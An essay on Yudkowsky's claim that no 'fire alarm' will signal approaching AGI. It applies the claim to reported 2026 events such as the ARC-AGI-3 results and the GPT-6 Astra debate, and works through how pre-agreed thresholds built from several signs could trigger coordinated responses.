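In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that no sign of approaching AGI would make people respond together. He began with an experiment, published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. About 75% of students reacted when they were alone, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

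The usual explanation is that each student tried to look calm while checking how the others reacted, and saw only people who looked calm. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. It works even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false or drills. Yudkowsky expected AI progress to produce many warning signs but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because someone could always argue that a new feat had turned out to be easier than people thought.

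He also doubted that experts would know when AGI was close. At a conference, he asked a panel of leading researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas. He argued that if they found it so hard to say what was two years away, nobody should trust their confidence that AGI was decades away. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew.

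The Wright example is less convincing than the panel, because it is easy to remember a forecast that failed spectacularly and forget the many people who said "fifty years" and were right. A forecast can also be reasonable and still give no warning. If a breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening each year, the expected wait is 1/0.05, or 20 years. A forecaster who knows only this will say "20 years" every year, including the year it happens. This supports Yudkowsky's conclusion that people shouldn't wait for experts to agree that AGI is near.

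### Did anyone hear an alarm in 2026?

ARC-AGI-3 was nearly a sign that people had agreed on in advance. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in April 2026 that the best models scored below 1%, and that Chollet said any rapid improvement would represent real progress toward AGI. Semafor suggested the test could be a useful early warning. Five months later, Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness.

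People disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman says he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but leaves users to decide. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Marcus, who co-wrote the ten-domain definition, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* quotes a researcher who rejects the claim because no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge it by.

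The score rose dramatically, but people still disagreed about whether it meant that AGI was here, close or neither, much as Yudkowsky had predicted.

But people can respond to a particular danger without first agreeing on what counts as AGI. Live Science reports that AI executives jointly called for a slowdown in AI research, and that OpenAI abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. When company heads say publicly that development is moving too fast, others risk less embarrassment by agreeing, which is part of what a fire alarm does. Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant enough for such talk shortly before AGI arrived, so these events don't refute him.

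### Agreeing on the response beforehand

People obey fire alarms partly because they practiced fire drills at school. Someone decided before any fire what the bell would mean and where everyone should go. Thresholds for AI could partly serve the same purpose if people agreed in advance on both the test and the response.

OpenAI's safety framework contains a threshold of this kind. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems and build working attacks largely by itself. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra was the first model to cross it, and that OpenAI restricted the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. It could do this without deciding whether Astra was AGI. However, OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra crossed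 it and chose the response, and no competitor had to do the same.

In August 2025 Forrester, a consultancy, defined AGI by its ability to learn by itself, collaborate, and build software tools. It expected a first stage, "competent AGI", between 2026 and 2030. In September 2026 it announced that Astra had reached that stage, though only just in some respects. Forrester's reasoning was easy to check because it had published its criteria in advance, but the criteria were loose. The first stage requires a system to work effectively only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which many people would not call general. Forrester also claimed that this stage had come a year earlier than anyone thought remotely possible, although 2026 was within its own forecast.

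An agreement based on several signs would be harder to trigger by accident. As an invented example, suppose each of three signs has an 80% chance of appearing if general AI is close and a 20% chance if it isn't, and that the signs are independent in both cases.

| Rule for sounding the alarm | Chance if general AI is close | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen sign appears | 80% | 20% |
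| Any of the three appears | 99% | 49% |
| At least two appear | 90% | 10% |
| All three appear | 51% | 1% |

Requiring two signs out of three is better in both respects than relying on one. But if all three tests depend on the same skill, such as solving short problems with clear answers, the signs will tend to appear together. If they always do, three signs are no better than one. It would therefore help to choose signs that a narrow system would have to fake in different ways, such as learning unfamiliar games, running a real shop for months, and directing people with no factory experience to make a new product.

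The choice of rule also depends on what the warning would trigger. If it only requires companies to let independent experts examine a model, false alarms do little harm, and one sign could be enough. If it requires them to stop training for a year, companies and governments will probably demand more evidence. They would also have to decide who declares that a sign has appeared. Concrete red lines can miss the danger, as one of the researchers interviewed in 2025 warned, so the agreement would need a way to replace a test that companies had learned to pass or avoid. Otherwise, people could end up arguing about the test when they had planned to act.
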